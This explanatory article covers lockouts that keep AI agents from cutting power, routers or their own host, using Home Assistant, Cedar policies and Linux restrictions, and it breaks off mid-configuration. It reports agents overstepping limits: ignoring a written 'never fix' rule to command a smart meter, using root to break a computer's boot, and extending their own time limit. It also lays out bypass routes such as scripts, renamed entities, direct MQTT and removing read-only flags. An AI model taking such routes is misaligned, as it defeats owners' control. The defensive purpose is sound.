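# Hard-coded lockouts for AI agents: power, networks, the agent's own host and other resources kept out of reach

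## What a lockout is and why power, networks and the host are singled out

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as sending messages, editing files, running commands or switching devices on and off, and carries them out through tools. A lockout is a rule outside the model that blocks some of those actions regardless of the agent's instructions or conclusions. Lockouts usually cover electrical power, network equipment and the host, which is the machine and operating system that run the agent's software.

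A prompt rule, such as "never restart the router" in the agent's instructions, is weaker than a lockout because it only affects what the model is likely to request. A lockout blocks a forbidden request even if the model makes it.

In an example house, a small server in a cupboard runs the agent's software, which calls a language model over the internet. A router connects the server to the other devices and to the outside world. A backup supply with a 600 watt-hour (Wh) battery keeps the server and router running through a power cut, and charges through a smart plug that the agent can switch. A much larger home battery of 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) stores electricity for the whole house. The agent can also reach the heating, the lights and a smoke alarm.

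Turning off the plug can eventually cut power to both the server and the router, although it looks like the least important item here. An agent that turns it off to save electricity sees no problem at first because the backup supply takes over. If the server and router draw 30 watts between them, a full backup supply runs them for at most 20 hours, so both lose power the next day.

### How an agent acts, and where a check can stop it

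A language model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as "switch", "backup plug" and "off". The program around the model, which developers often call the harness, reads the request and passes it to the tool. In the house, the tool belongs to a home automation server, which looks up the plug and sends it a command that opens a relay and stops the current. The harness then adds the server's reply to the text from which the model generates its next step.

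Official descriptions divide the agent similarly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies co-wrote in 2026, lists the model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

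Each hand-over between these parts is a place for a check.

| Where the check sits | Example in the house | Who can change the rule | What happens if the agent errs or an attacker steers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Do not touch the router" in the agent's instructions | Whoever writes the instructions; in effect, also anyone whose text the agent reads | Nothing prevents the action |
| Tool wrapper, inside the harness | The harness drops any call that names the router | Whoever controls the harness's settings, including the agent if it can edit them | The named call fails; a script with the same effect may get through |
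| Receiving server | The home automation server does not offer the router to the agent | The server's administrator | The call fails, unless the agent has another route to the device |
| Operating system | The agent's account has no right to shut down the server | An administrator of the host | The command fails, and so do scripts that the agent starts; an agent with administrator rights can lift the limit |
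| Hardware | The backup supply uses an ordinary socket with no smart plug | A person standing in front of it | The agent has no command to send |

The prompt is the weakest of these places because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can work like an order from the owner. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested it on two small open-weights models, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of defence and model. With a warning in the prompt, the share of episodes in which the model obeyed the attacker fell from 67 to 65 percent for the smaller model and from 86 to 55 percent for the larger one. The team then added a check outside the model that allowed only the calls the user's task required. With this check in place,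 the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 percent of episodes, but the check let through only 1.3 and 7.7 percent.

A different defence on the model's side, which marked untrusted text and added a second model as a detector, cut obedience to 12 and 0 percent, so on the larger model it beat the external check. The attacks in these tests were static. In a simulation with an attacker who kept trying, every prompt-side defence failed every time, while the external check allowed no severe actions. But the simulation assumed that prompt-side defences wear down under repeated attack, and the larger model's real results contradict that assumption. Earlier work by Nasr and colleagues, which Aljumaily and colleagues cite, supports that assumption better. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

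An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. A prompt rule against switching the machine off would not prevent this.

Checks outside the model differ in which actions they cover. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enforces permission rules in its tool wrapper. According to Anthropic, prompt instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. A rule against a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. A support page from the University of Vermont compares these rules with the sandbox, a boundary that the operating system's kernel imposes on shell commands and every process they start. The sandbox applies whatever the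 command does, but it does not cover the program's built-in tool for reading files, which the permission rules do cover.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent systems and finds the same trade-off. Checks on tool calls can miss what a tool does after it starts. Checks on processes and network requests cover those later actions, but their precision depends on how well someone has translated the intended restriction into rules about the requests and objects being checked. For example, "Do not switch off the router" is easy to write as a rule about a named tool but awkward to write as one about network packets.

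A receiving server sits between the two, since it knows its own devices and can refuse a call from any program. But it protects only as much as its owner has configured. Home Assistant, a widely used home automation program, can accept agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications find and call another program's tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page describes one set of tools that reaches only the devices the owner has exposed and another that can perform any action, and by default an agent may use both.

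### Free, ask first, read-only, never

An owner can give each resource one of four settings. "Free" lets the agent act without asking, which suits the lights. "Ask first" pauses the action until a person approves it, which might suit a change to the heating schedule. "Read-only" lets the agent see a resource but not change it, so it can report that the smoke alarm's battery is low but cannot silence the alarm. "Never" blocks any change by the agent and doesn't show an approval window.

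Existing products have most of this scheme. Anthropic's Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. *Mesa-core*, a software library for agents that control Home Assistant, takes a device and an action and returns whether the action is allowed, requires asking the user first, or is forbidden. The same kinds of rules can make a resource read-only by allowing reads and denying writes.

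Requiring an agent to ask first gives weaker protection than forbidding an action outright. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat the two as answers to separate questions, "When must it ask?" and "What can it touch?", and assign the second to the operating system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that human judgment has a chance to intervene. But reviewers make mistakes, and an agent can ask again. If a reviewer catches nine bad requests in ten, an agent that makes 20 of them has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one approved.

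Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model under an attacker's full control that could repeatedly request human approval, the only barrier to a severe action. Such an action got through in 92.6 percent of episodes when the reviewer never tired, and in every episode when the simulation included fatigue. Automatically refusing requests after a fixed number restored a limit on this risk. The simulated reviewer was a formula rather than a person, so the exact percentages mean little. But repeated requests also give a real reviewer more chances to approve a severe action, so allowing approval weakens a lockout on a resource that must not change.

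The term "hard-coded" is slightly misleading, because most lockouts are lines in a configuration file that the owner can edit. A lockout must refuse the same request every time, and nothing the agent writes or runs can change that. *Agenra* (2026), a design for a system that authorises agents' tool calls, lets the agent submit calls for execution but not change the policy or issue approvals. It also requires protection against modification for both the checking program and the path from it to the tools. A deny rule is therefore not a lockout if the agent can edit the file that contains it or remove the rule by restarting the harness with different settings.

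### Three reasons to protect power, the network and the host

Some of the danger is physical. Pipes can burst if a house's heating stops in a hard frost, and people can die if a smoke alarm is disabled. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), an essay about connecting an agent to Home Assistant, gives the example of an agent told to "Make the house comfortable". If the agent can control locks and alarms, it might unlock a door for airflow or disable an alarm that seemed to interfere with comfort, since the instruction forbids neither. The essay proposes blocking such calls with Cedar, a language for writing access policies, though its author had not yet connected the components. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, Aljumaily and colleagues similarly scored changes to configuration and equipment setpoints at 9, above deleting a file at 7.

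The agent can also disable something it needs to run. It can fix most mistakes because it sees the result and tries again; if it turns off the wrong light, it can turn the light back on. But suppose it restarts the router as a person would, by switching it off, waiting ten seconds and switching it on. Switching the router off disconnects the agent from the model that generates its next step, so the router stays off until someone comes home. Shutting down the host also stops the agent, so someone else has to turn the host back on.

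People need these resources to stop the agent and to recover from what it has done. An owner who is away reaches the server through the router, and the logs that show what happened are on the host. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that people be able to monitor and interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards, and none of that works over a dead connection. In the same guidance, it notes that some systems misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. The case for a lockout doesn't depend on how common that is, because an agent that disables its own off switch by accident also leaves the owner unable to stop it.

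These reasons don't apply equally to every device. A router rarely hurts anyone directly, but it belongs on the list because losing it cuts off both the agent and the owner. A bad heating setting can do damage, but the agent stays connected and the owner can still intervene, so fixed temperature limits enforced by a separate controller may be enough. Where the equipment itself is dangerous, engineers add interlocks, circuits that physically prevent a hazardous state. The smart plug needs protection because of what it powers, and would be harmless if it powered a lamp.

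### The older security principles

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a version of this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs. An agent with a command line is in much the same position, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

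Anderson's report bases its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be laid out as a table with users and programs down the side, resources across the top and permitted operations in the cells. In the house, the agent's row would hold "read, switch" under the lights, "read" under the smoke alarm and nothing under the router. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system, and found that it suspended its memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because nobody could fully verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model with billions of parameters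 is much further from being small enough to verify, which is a good reason not to let a model be the final judge of its own tool calls.

Current research applies the idea directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and places the enforcement layer entirely outside it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back each call t the agent proposes and computes the state that would follow from the current state s, written s′ = Δ(s, t). The monitor then applies a policy Π to s′, which yields either "allow" or "block". If the call is blocked, the monitor discards s′ and returns the reason to the agent. Because the policy applies to the resulting state, a rule that the backup supply must have mains power would stop the agent from switching off the plug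 even if no rule mentioned the plug, but only if Δ included the fact that the plug feeds the supply. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that maintain industrial equipment, also uses physical knowledge, rejecting values that do not fit a calibrated model of the machine.

Saltzer and Schroeder supplied the principles for what such a monitor should permit. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. They argue that this default makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something that should be blocked, and in normal use nobody may notice.

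This is a problem for lockouts, which people tend to write as prohibitions. An owner who forbids the router, the server and the backup supply has probably forgotten the plug, and as *Agenra* acknowledges, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. An allowlist names the permitted actions and refuses the rest, so it blocks the plug even if nobody thought of it. Deny rules are still useful alongside an allowlist. *Childproofing the Control Plane* describes how an agent's authority grows by small additions, first lights, then thermostats, then the garage, until it approaches control of the whole home. If deny rules take precedence, a careless later addition to the allowlist will not give the agent access to the router.

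Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. Similarly, if an agent's lockout loads a minute after the agent starts, or an update switches the lockout off for an evening, the agent can reach the router during that time.

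Least privilege means giving every program only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Drawing those rights narrowly makes a large difference. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 working variants of their attacks against increasingly strict monitors. A list of permitted tools, with no check on how the agent used them, let 27 through. Simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, more careful checks let 6 through, and a monitor that granted only the rights needed for the task at hand let 1 through. In their simulation of ordinary work without attacks, agents under the strictest monitor still completed 98 percent of tasks.

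## Home automation: keeping an agent away from the router, the battery and its own server

An agent's reach in the example house depends first on the tools that the home automation server offers it. Home Assistant calls everything it can read or control an "entity", including lamps, locks, the relay in a smart plug and software such as scripts. It calls operations on entities and on the system itself "actions". Home Assistant's *List of available actions* includes turning on a light, setting a thermostat and restarting the system. An agent allowed to perform any action can therefore turn off the plug that powers the router and stop the server that would turn the plug back on.

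### What the tool servers offer

Home Assistant used to give language models much less access. An older version of its developer documentation describes an interface that reaches only the entities the owner has exposed and performs no administrative tasks. The current MCP server limits only its "Device control" tools to exposed entities. Its second set of tools can perform any action, read every entity and log, and reload integrations (the components that connect particular devices and services).

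Only administrators can use the second set, but this does little to restrict an agent under the default settings. According to Home Assistant, the main address of a new installation offers every set of tools and requires an administrator account, so an owner who follows the standard steps signs the agent in as an administrator. By default, that address also offers any sets that other integrations add later.

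An owner can limit the agent's access in several ways. The main address has one setting that selects which sets of tools to offer and another that offers only tools marked read-only. Neither setting applies to the separate address that Home Assistant gives each set, so an agent with an administrator's login could bypass both by connecting directly to the fuller set's address. A safer arrangement is to give the agent an ordinary account and connect it to the Device control address, the only one that doesn't require an administrator. The owner would then expose only the lights and the heating.

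Voice assistants also use that list of exposed entities, so an owner who exposes the backup plug to switch it by voice also exposes it to the agent.

HA-MCP, a separate community project, gives an agent far more control. The 87 tools in version 9.3.0 can restart Home Assistant, install updates, manage backups, remove devices, edit automations and call any action. One tool, described in HA-MCP's *Tool Explorer*, installs, uninstalls, starts, stops and restarts add-ons, which are programs that run alongside Home Assistant. HA-MCP can itself run as an add-on, so an agent could stop the program it acts through. HA-MCP's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* describes the built-in server as operating devices and HA-MCP as administering the system. That comparison is now out of date, since the built-in server's second set of tools can also perform any action.

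HA-MCP's developers recommend running it inside Home Assistant under an administrator account. The owner can disable individual tools, require approval for some calls, make the whole server read-only and rely on automatic backups of edits, but a few of these safeguards are weaker than they look.

The owner can make a single connection read-only by adding "/readonly" to the server's address. According to HA-MCP, the same credentials still work at the ordinary address, so an agent that can edit its own connection settings could remove "/readonly". The tool list also includes "ha_manage_security_policy", which, judging by its name, manages the approval rules. An owner who relies on those rules should disable that tool first. An optional mode sorts tools into reading, writing and deleting so the owner can set different approvals for each, but dimming a lamp and cutting power to the router both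 count as writing.

openHAB, another home automation program, starts from more cautious defaults. Its MCP add-on leaves full access to the program's interface switched off, along with scripting, and the documentation warns owners to enable them only for an assistant they trust that far. This is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, although the basic tools can still create automation rules.

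With the larger set of tools, an agent can read the logs and edit the configuration, so it can do much of the tedious work of building automations and finding out why one failed. But these jobs are occasional, so an owner could connect HA-MCP while sitting at the keyboard, disconnect it afterwards, and leave the agent that runs all day on the ordinary account.

### Checking each call against a Cedar policy

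Exposing an entity to an agent lets it perform every operation the tools support on that entity. A written policy can limit access more precisely. In February 2026, Phil Windley proposed one in *Childproofing the Control Plane*, with OpenClaw as the agent and Cedar as the policy language. The agent software submits each tool call the agent proposes to Cedar and runs it only if Cedar allows it.

Each request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, here the agent. The action is the Home Assistant operation, such as "lock.unlock", and the resource is the entity, such as the front door lock. The context holds circumstances such as the hour or whether anyone is home. Policies come in two kinds, "permit" and "forbid", and each states which requests it matches. Cedar's decision rule is short:

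allow the request ⇔ at least one permit matches it, and no forbid matches it

Cedar denies every request by default, which is what makes an allowlist work. A new device stays out of the agent's reach until someone writes a permit that covers it.

A forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules, whatever their order. If the last matching rule took precedence, someone who appended "the agent may control all switches" would cancel an earlier ban on the backup plug, probably without noticing. The drawback is that an owner who wants an exception to a ban has to write it into the ban itself.

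Windley's sample policies forbid the agent from unlocking doors, opening the garage, disarming the alarm or changing automations and system settings. They let it control lights and heating, though one allows it to set the bedroom temperature only when someone is home and the hour is between 18 and 23. None of them mentions a router, a plug or a battery. Windley had demonstrated Cedar checking OpenClaw's tool calls but had not yet connected the setup to Home Assistant, so the household policies were untested sketches.

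As printed, some of the rules would not do what he intended. The garage rule checks whether the requested resource is the group "garage_devices" itself, instead of whether it belongs to that group, so a request to open a particular door doesn't match. The alarm rule forbids "alarm_control_panel.disarm", but Home Assistant's name for the action is "alarm_control_panel.alarm_disarm". Default denial hides both mistakes, because no permit covers the garage or the alarm. They would become apparent only after someone added a broad permit and the bans failed to override it. Checking the policies against a Cedar schema, which declares the actions and entity types that exist, would catch the wrong action name but not the wrong comparison.

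Missing data can also disable a forbid policy, because Cedar skips any policy whose condition refers to a value that the request lacks. A ban on switching the plug "when the backup battery is below half" would not apply whenever the battery reading failed to arrive. Bans on important equipment should therefore have no conditions that depend on sensor readings. Skipping a permit policy is safe, because it only stops the agent from doing something it could otherwise do, such as warming the bedroom that evening.

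A policy for the example house can be short. Its protected set (the resources the agent is locked out of and whatever they depend on) contains the router, the server, the backup supply, the plug that charges it, the home battery and the smoke alarm. "read_state" stands for any tool that only reads.

```
// 1. The agent may read the state of anything.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"house",
  action == Action::"read_state",
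  resource
);

// 2. It may switch the lights and set the heating.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"house",
  action in [
    Action::"light.turn_on",
    Action::"light.turn_off",
    Action::"climate.set_temperature"
  ],
  resource in Group::"comfort"
);

// 3. It may change nothing in the protected set.
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"house",
  action,
  resource in Group::"protected"
) unless { action == Action::"read_state" };
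```

| Request | Policies that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the kitchen light | 2 | Allowed |
| Read the smoke alarm's battery level | 1 | Allowed |
| Turn off the backup plug | 3 | Refused |
| Turn off the backup plug, after someone adds a permit for all switches | The new permit and 3 | Refused |
| Turn off a new plug that nobody has put in a group | None | Refused |
| Turn off that new plug, after someone adds a permit for all switches | The new permit | Allowed |
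| Run the "good night" script | None | Refused |

The ban protects the backup plug even if someone carelessly adds a permit for it. The new plug, which may turn out to feed something important, has only the default to protect it, and a careless permit would override that. Anyone who adds a device to the cupboard therefore has to update the group as well.

A restart has no target entity, so the software that builds the requests has to assign one. If it names the server as the resource, policy 3 blocks the restart even if someone later writes a broad permit. If it leaves the resource blank or invents another name, only the default denial blocks the restart, and a broad permit would override that.

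An agent may also be able to bypass the policy, because Windley's check runs in the agent software and Home Assistant itself still allows the forbidden actions. An agent that has a shell and can read the Home Assistant access token could send its request straight to the server without going through Cedar. To prevent this, the owner can run the check in a separate program, under an account the agent can't use, and keep the only copy of the token there.

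### Defaults by device type, and the plug that feeds the router

Few people will write Cedar policies for their house, so ready-made defaults matter. The permission library *Mesa-core* has four settings: "free", "ask first", "read-only" and "never". By default, lights are on "free", locks and alarm panels are on "never", and everything else is on "ask first". An owner can change the setting for one entity, a room or a whole type of device. When several rules apply, the library uses the most restrictive one. If plugs are on "ask first" and the cupboard is on "never", the backup plug in the cupboard gets "never". The library also blocks anything it can't verify.

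The library's developer, who publishes as sfox38, also wrote *Advanced Token Management (ATM)*, a tool server that resolves conflicts differently. ATM first looks for an outright denial on the entity, its device or its whole type, and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise it applies the most specific setting, so an owner can make all lights read-only except the one in the living room. Under a strict most-restrictive rule, the living-room light would be read-only too. ATM's method is more convenient for ordinary devices. For the protected set, both methods give the same result, since neither lets a narrow permission override an outright denial.

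The *Mesa-core* library only makes decisions and never contacts Home Assistant, so the tool server must act as the enforcement point, allowing or refusing each action based on the library's answers. If the server's programmer forgets to consult the library for one tool, that tool has no protection.

The evidence that this works in practice comes from one test. According to the *Mesa-core* announcement, version 2.0 of ATM, the first server to use the library, blocked 100 percent of actions on off-limits devices, while servers without the library blocked 10 to 16 percent. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, the language models or the servers in the comparison. sfox38, who published the results, developed both the library and ATM.

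The 100 percent figure is believable, because a deterministic check that receives every call and has the device marked "never" should refuse every time. The other servers had no such rule to apply, so their 10 to 16 percent may reflect the models' own refusals or failed calls. The sample size isn't given, and even thirty attempts without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The result supports the claim that direct calls to a marked device fail, but an owner still has to know which devices to mark.

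The defaults don't help much with that. Home Assistant normally classes a smart plug as a switch, so *Mesa-core* would put the backup plug on "ask first". Suppose the agent asks to turn it off overnight to save electricity. The approval step works as designed, but the owner sees a small, sensible request and no reason to refuse, so they approve it and the backup supply runs out the next day.

The protection can be even weaker if a plug is set to appear as a light, which Home Assistant allows and is useful when the plug powers a lamp. If the owner later moves that plug to the cupboard and forgets to change its type, it keeps the default for lights, "free", and the agent can cut the power without asking. ATM has an extra switch for what it calls physical control, which the owner must turn on before an agent can operate locks, alarms, garage doors or blinds, but it doesn't cover plugs.

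The danger here comes from what someone has plugged into the device. The device's type doesn't show that, and Home Assistant can't detect it. *Mesa-core* lets an owner attach a profile to an entity that records its purpose and whether its effects are reversible. That profile would be a good place to note that the plug feeds the router's backup supply, but a person has to trace what each protected device depends on and enter it. The right setting for this plug is an explicit "never".

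### Indirect reach

Setting the plug to "never" blocks requests that name the plug, but the agent may still have indirect reach, which is the ability to affect a protected resource through a permitted one. Home automation has many such routes because it is designed to make one thing trigger another.

A script is a stored sequence of actions, and a scene is a stored set of device states. sfox38 warns that ATM checks only whether the agent may run the script or scene. Home Assistant then carries out the contents with its own permissions. If the "good night" script turns off every plug downstairs, an agent allowed to run it can turn off the backup plug.

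The owner can close this route by permitting scripts and scenes one at a time, after reading them, and by treating each as strictly as the most sensitive device in it. Some scripts accept a device name as an input. An agent allowed to run one of these may be able to switch any device, so it shouldn't have that permission. Home Assistant can also apply a scene defined in the request itself, with the affected devices listed in the details rather than as the target. Checking only the target would miss them. An agent that needs only a few stored scenes can do without this action.

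An automation is a rule that runs when something happens. As with scripts, an agent with permission to trigger automations can use them to control devices it can't control directly. An agent without that permission can still set off an automation by causing the event it responds to. Suppose an automation turns off standby equipment, including the backup plug, whenever "holiday mode" is on. An agent that may switch on holiday mode can then turn off the plug, even if it isn't allowed to control the plug or trigger the automation. The remedy is to search the automations for protected devices and remove any that appear.

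Some automations protect equipment, such as one that turns the plug back on when the backup battery runs low. Disabling that automation has no immediate effect, but it leaves the house without a safety margin when the battery runs low. Windley's policies forbid the agent to disable automations, and the protected set should include any automation that guards something in it.

**New and edited automations.** Permission to write automations is broader than permission to run them. In ATM, one setting lets an agent write automations for the whole system, whatever its permissions on individual devices. An agent that can't control the plug can therefore write a rule that switches it off at three in the morning. openHAB's documentation advertises rules that run when nobody is chatting with the assistant, and its example prompts include turning off the kitchen light at ten that night. In ATM, the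 owner can cancel an agent's access token with one click, which closes its open connections at once, but Home Assistant would still run the automations the agent had written.

Checking the automations an agent writes is hard, because an automation can work out the name of its target while it runs. Running each automation with its author's permissions would solve this, but Home Assistant doesn't do so. For now, the reliable solution is to deny the agent any tools that can write automations, including those that edit configuration files. The agent can still draft an automation as text for the owner to read and install. This is somewhat less convenient, and it gives up one of the main attractions of connecting an agent. An owner who finds this too restrictive could allow edits in supervised sessions and review the list of automations afterwards.

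**Groups and rooms.** The command "turn off everything in the hall" names a room, so a check that compares "hall" with a list of forbidden devices finds no match. ATM expands a room or device into its individual entities before checking them, then drops those the agent may not control, so the lights go off but the backup plug stays on. Groups need the same treatment, because Home Assistant can present several switches as one entity with its own name. HA-MCP has a tool that creates and changes groups, so an agent using that server could make such a group itself. The groups in the Cedar policy are separate from Home Assistant's, and someone has to keep the two consistent.

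A ban on "switch.backup_plug" stops working if someone renames the entity "switch.plug_2". The agent might even do this accidentally while tidying up names. openHAB's tools can also create a new item and link it to an existing device's control channel, which gives the same relay a second name. Rules should refer to a permanent device identifier where the software provides one, and the agent should not be allowed to rename, create or link entities. Even without these measures, an allowlist limits the damage because the new name isn't on it. ATM also refuses action requests for entities that aren't in Home Assistant's registry.

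A second tool server can bypass these lockouts. ATM's access tokens work only with ATM, so an owner who also wants HA-MCP has to give it one of Home Assistant's own tokens. sfox38 notes that servers of this kind call Home Assistant directly. An agent connected to both could therefore still control the plug through HA-MCP, even with the plug locked in ATM.

### A command to a smart meter

An agent may not need Home Assistant to control household devices, because many of them take commands over MQTT, a messaging protocol in which a central program, the broker, passes messages to the devices that subscribe to a topic. SkillShield's *Claude Code Violated My Rules 13 Times* (March 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to analyse a time zone setting on a home system. The instructions file contained the rule "Analyze, propose, wait for decision. NEVER fix immediately." Claude Code nevertheless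 ran a command that published the value 99 to the topic "bastian/cmnd/Timezone", and the message went to a smart meter running Tasmota, an open-source firmware for home devices. The developer had already counted at least a dozen breaches of the rule and had complained in a GitHub issue.

The rule was in CLAUDE.md, a file that Anthropic says Claude reads at the start of every session. That makes it a prompt rule, and nothing outside the prompt blocked the command. Anthropic has recorded similar behaviour inside the company, including an attempt to run migrations against a production database, and attributes it to models taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend.

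The agent wrote to the meter's configuration, although SkillShield's article calls the command a harmless query of the current time zone. According to Tasmota's *Commands*, a command returns the current setting when it has no value attached. This one had the value 99, which tells the device to use its stored rules for standard and daylight-saving time. In the forum thread *Put in time tasmota*, Mario asked how to set the clock on such a device, and another user told him to type "timezone" to see the setting and "timezone 99" to change it to local time. The likely harm was small, perhaps some readings with the wrong hour, and nothing changed if the meter already had that setting.

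The case is a single account, retold by a company that sells a scanner for agent add-ons, so it can't establish how often agents do this. The scanner probably wouldn't have helped, because it inspects add-ons before installation and this agent used an ordinary command-line program. But the mechanism matters for the example house because Tasmota also runs on smart plugs, where the command "Power" with the value "off" opens the relay. If the backup plug ran Tasmota, a message of the same form, with the plug's name and this command and value in place of the meter's, would cut its power, bypassing both Home Assistant's list of exposed devices and the Cedar policy.

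The broker can refuse such messages. Mosquitto, a widely used broker, lets an administrator list the topics that each account may read and write. The agent's account could be allowed to read the topics on which devices report their state, but not to publish to any topic containing "cmnd". The agent must then have no access to Home Assistant's own broker password, because that account can publish to those topics. Tasmota also accepts commands as web requests, which don't pass through the broker. Setting a password on the device helps, and so does a firewall rule that lets Home Assistant contact the plugs but blocks the agent's machine. In the example house, Home Assistant and the agent run on the same small server, so a firewall elsewhere on the network can't distinguish their requests. The owner would have to move the agent to a separate machine or restrict its account in the server's operating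 system.

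## The agent's own host: coding agents with shell access

Restricting an agent's operating system account matters most when the agent has a shell, a text interface for running commands. Coding agents need a shell to compile programs, install packages and run tests. With the same shell they can damage the machine they run on or any other machine that accepts their login, and both happened in 2024.

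### Two incidents from 2024

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had an agent that let Claude run commands from his laptop and read their output. He wanted to reach his desktop computer over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another machine, but didn't know its address on his home network. According to his account, reproduced by Neowin, he asked the agent to log in as "buck" to the computer on the network that accepted SSH connections, then walked away and forgot about it for ten minutes.

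The agent found the desktop and logged in. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, it needed no password because Shlegeris used SSH keys, and the "buck" account could run commands as root, the Linux administrator. The agent then upgraded a batch of software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. The machine was not running the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings for GRUB, the program that starts Linux. "Unfortunately, the computer no longer boots," Shlegeris wrote. He had seen what the agent was doing and let it continue because it amused him.

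The agent was hosted on the laptop but damaged the desktop, so a lockout on the laptop's boot files would not have prevented the damage. Shlegeris could have prevented it by giving the agent a desktop account without administrator rights, or by blocking its connections to other machines in the house.

The second incident did affect the host. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose research ideas, edit experiment code, run it and write up the results. In one run, the system edited its script so that the script launched itself, and Python processes multiplied until a person intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint at every update step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

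The last example shows that a limit doesn't restrain an agent that can edit it. Some readers took it as a machine breaking its rules, but the system had no known instruction to leave the time limit alone, and editing the experiment code was its job. Sakana AI had run the generated code with very little isolation from the machine, and it recommends a sandbox.

### What the host includes

An agent can disable its host without running a shutdown command. The table lists the parts of the host that a lockout has to cover.

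| Part of the host | What an agent could do | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot configuration | Leave the machine unable to start | No administrator rights; read-only system directories | An administrator runs a script that the agent wrote |
| Process supervisor, which starts and restarts services | Disable the service that restarts the agent | No administrator rights | The agent stops its own processes |
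| Disk and memory | Fill them, so that other programs fail | Limits on the agent's account | The limit sits in code that the agent edits |
| The agent's own settings | Delete a deny rule | Settings that only an administrator can write | The agent starts a second copy of the harness with other settings |
| Credentials | Log in to another machine or act as an administrator | A separate account or program holds them | A read-only file is still readable |
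| Logs | Erase the record of a mistake | Another account writes them and copies them elsewhere | The harness keeps its own history where the agent can edit it |
| Policy file | Permit what the owner forbade | An administrator owns it, outside the agent's working directory | The program that checks the policy runs under the agent's account |

### How the operating system enforces the limits

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of such restrictions for Linux. The researchers built the set for Boundary-Bench, a tool that measures how restrictions affect coding agents.

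The agent runs under an ordinary user account that can't switch to root. A kernel flag stops every program the agent starts from gaining extra rights, and the setup removes the permission that lets some programs run as root for anyone. The kernel then blocks the agent from mounting a disk or changing the firewall. Every program the agent launches inherits these limits, including scripts started by other scripts.

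An ordinary account can still perform privileged actions indirectly. On many Linux desktops, a logged-in user can restart the computer without a password because a privileged service does it for them. An account that can control Docker, a program for running software in containers, can usually gain root access. The agent therefore needs its own account, without the group memberships that a developer's account accumulates.

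**Read-only mounts.** Boundary-Bench mounts the system directories read-only for the agent, including those that hold boot files, system settings and installed programs. An ordinary user can't write to most of them anyway, so the mounts mainly protect files whose permissions are too loose. The agent can write only to its working directories, temporary storage and a few directories that the harness needs. The mounts don't hide anything, so a password in a readable file is still exposed.

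Linux can cap the memory and the number of processes that a group of programs can use. With a process cap, the AI Scientist's self-launching script would have failed at the limit while the rest of the machine kept working. A 50-gigabyte disk quota would have stopped the checkpoints long before they took up about a terabyte.

**The network proxy.** In the strictest Boundary-Bench setting, all traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay that filters connections. It allows connections to 205 domains that developers commonly use, including the services that run the models, and blocks all others. The agent can't stop or reconfigure the proxy because root owns it, and a firewall rejects any connection that doesn't go through it. The firewall also blocks private addresses, which home networks use, so this setup would have stopped Shlegeris's agent from reaching the desktop.

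The firewall rule applies only to the agent's user account. In the example house, where Home Assistant and the agent share a server, such a rule could block the agent's messages to the smart plugs while letting Home Assistant's through.

The proxy does less to keep data in. Its list allows every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. When the proxy blocked a model's usual download site, Davidovich and colleagues fetched identical files from Amazon storage instead.

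On a server that uses systemd, the process supervisor on most Linux systems, the owner of the example house could set most of these limits in the file that defines the agent's service:

```
[Service]
# An ordinary account that can't gain rights
User=house-agent
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=

# Everything read-only except one directory
ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
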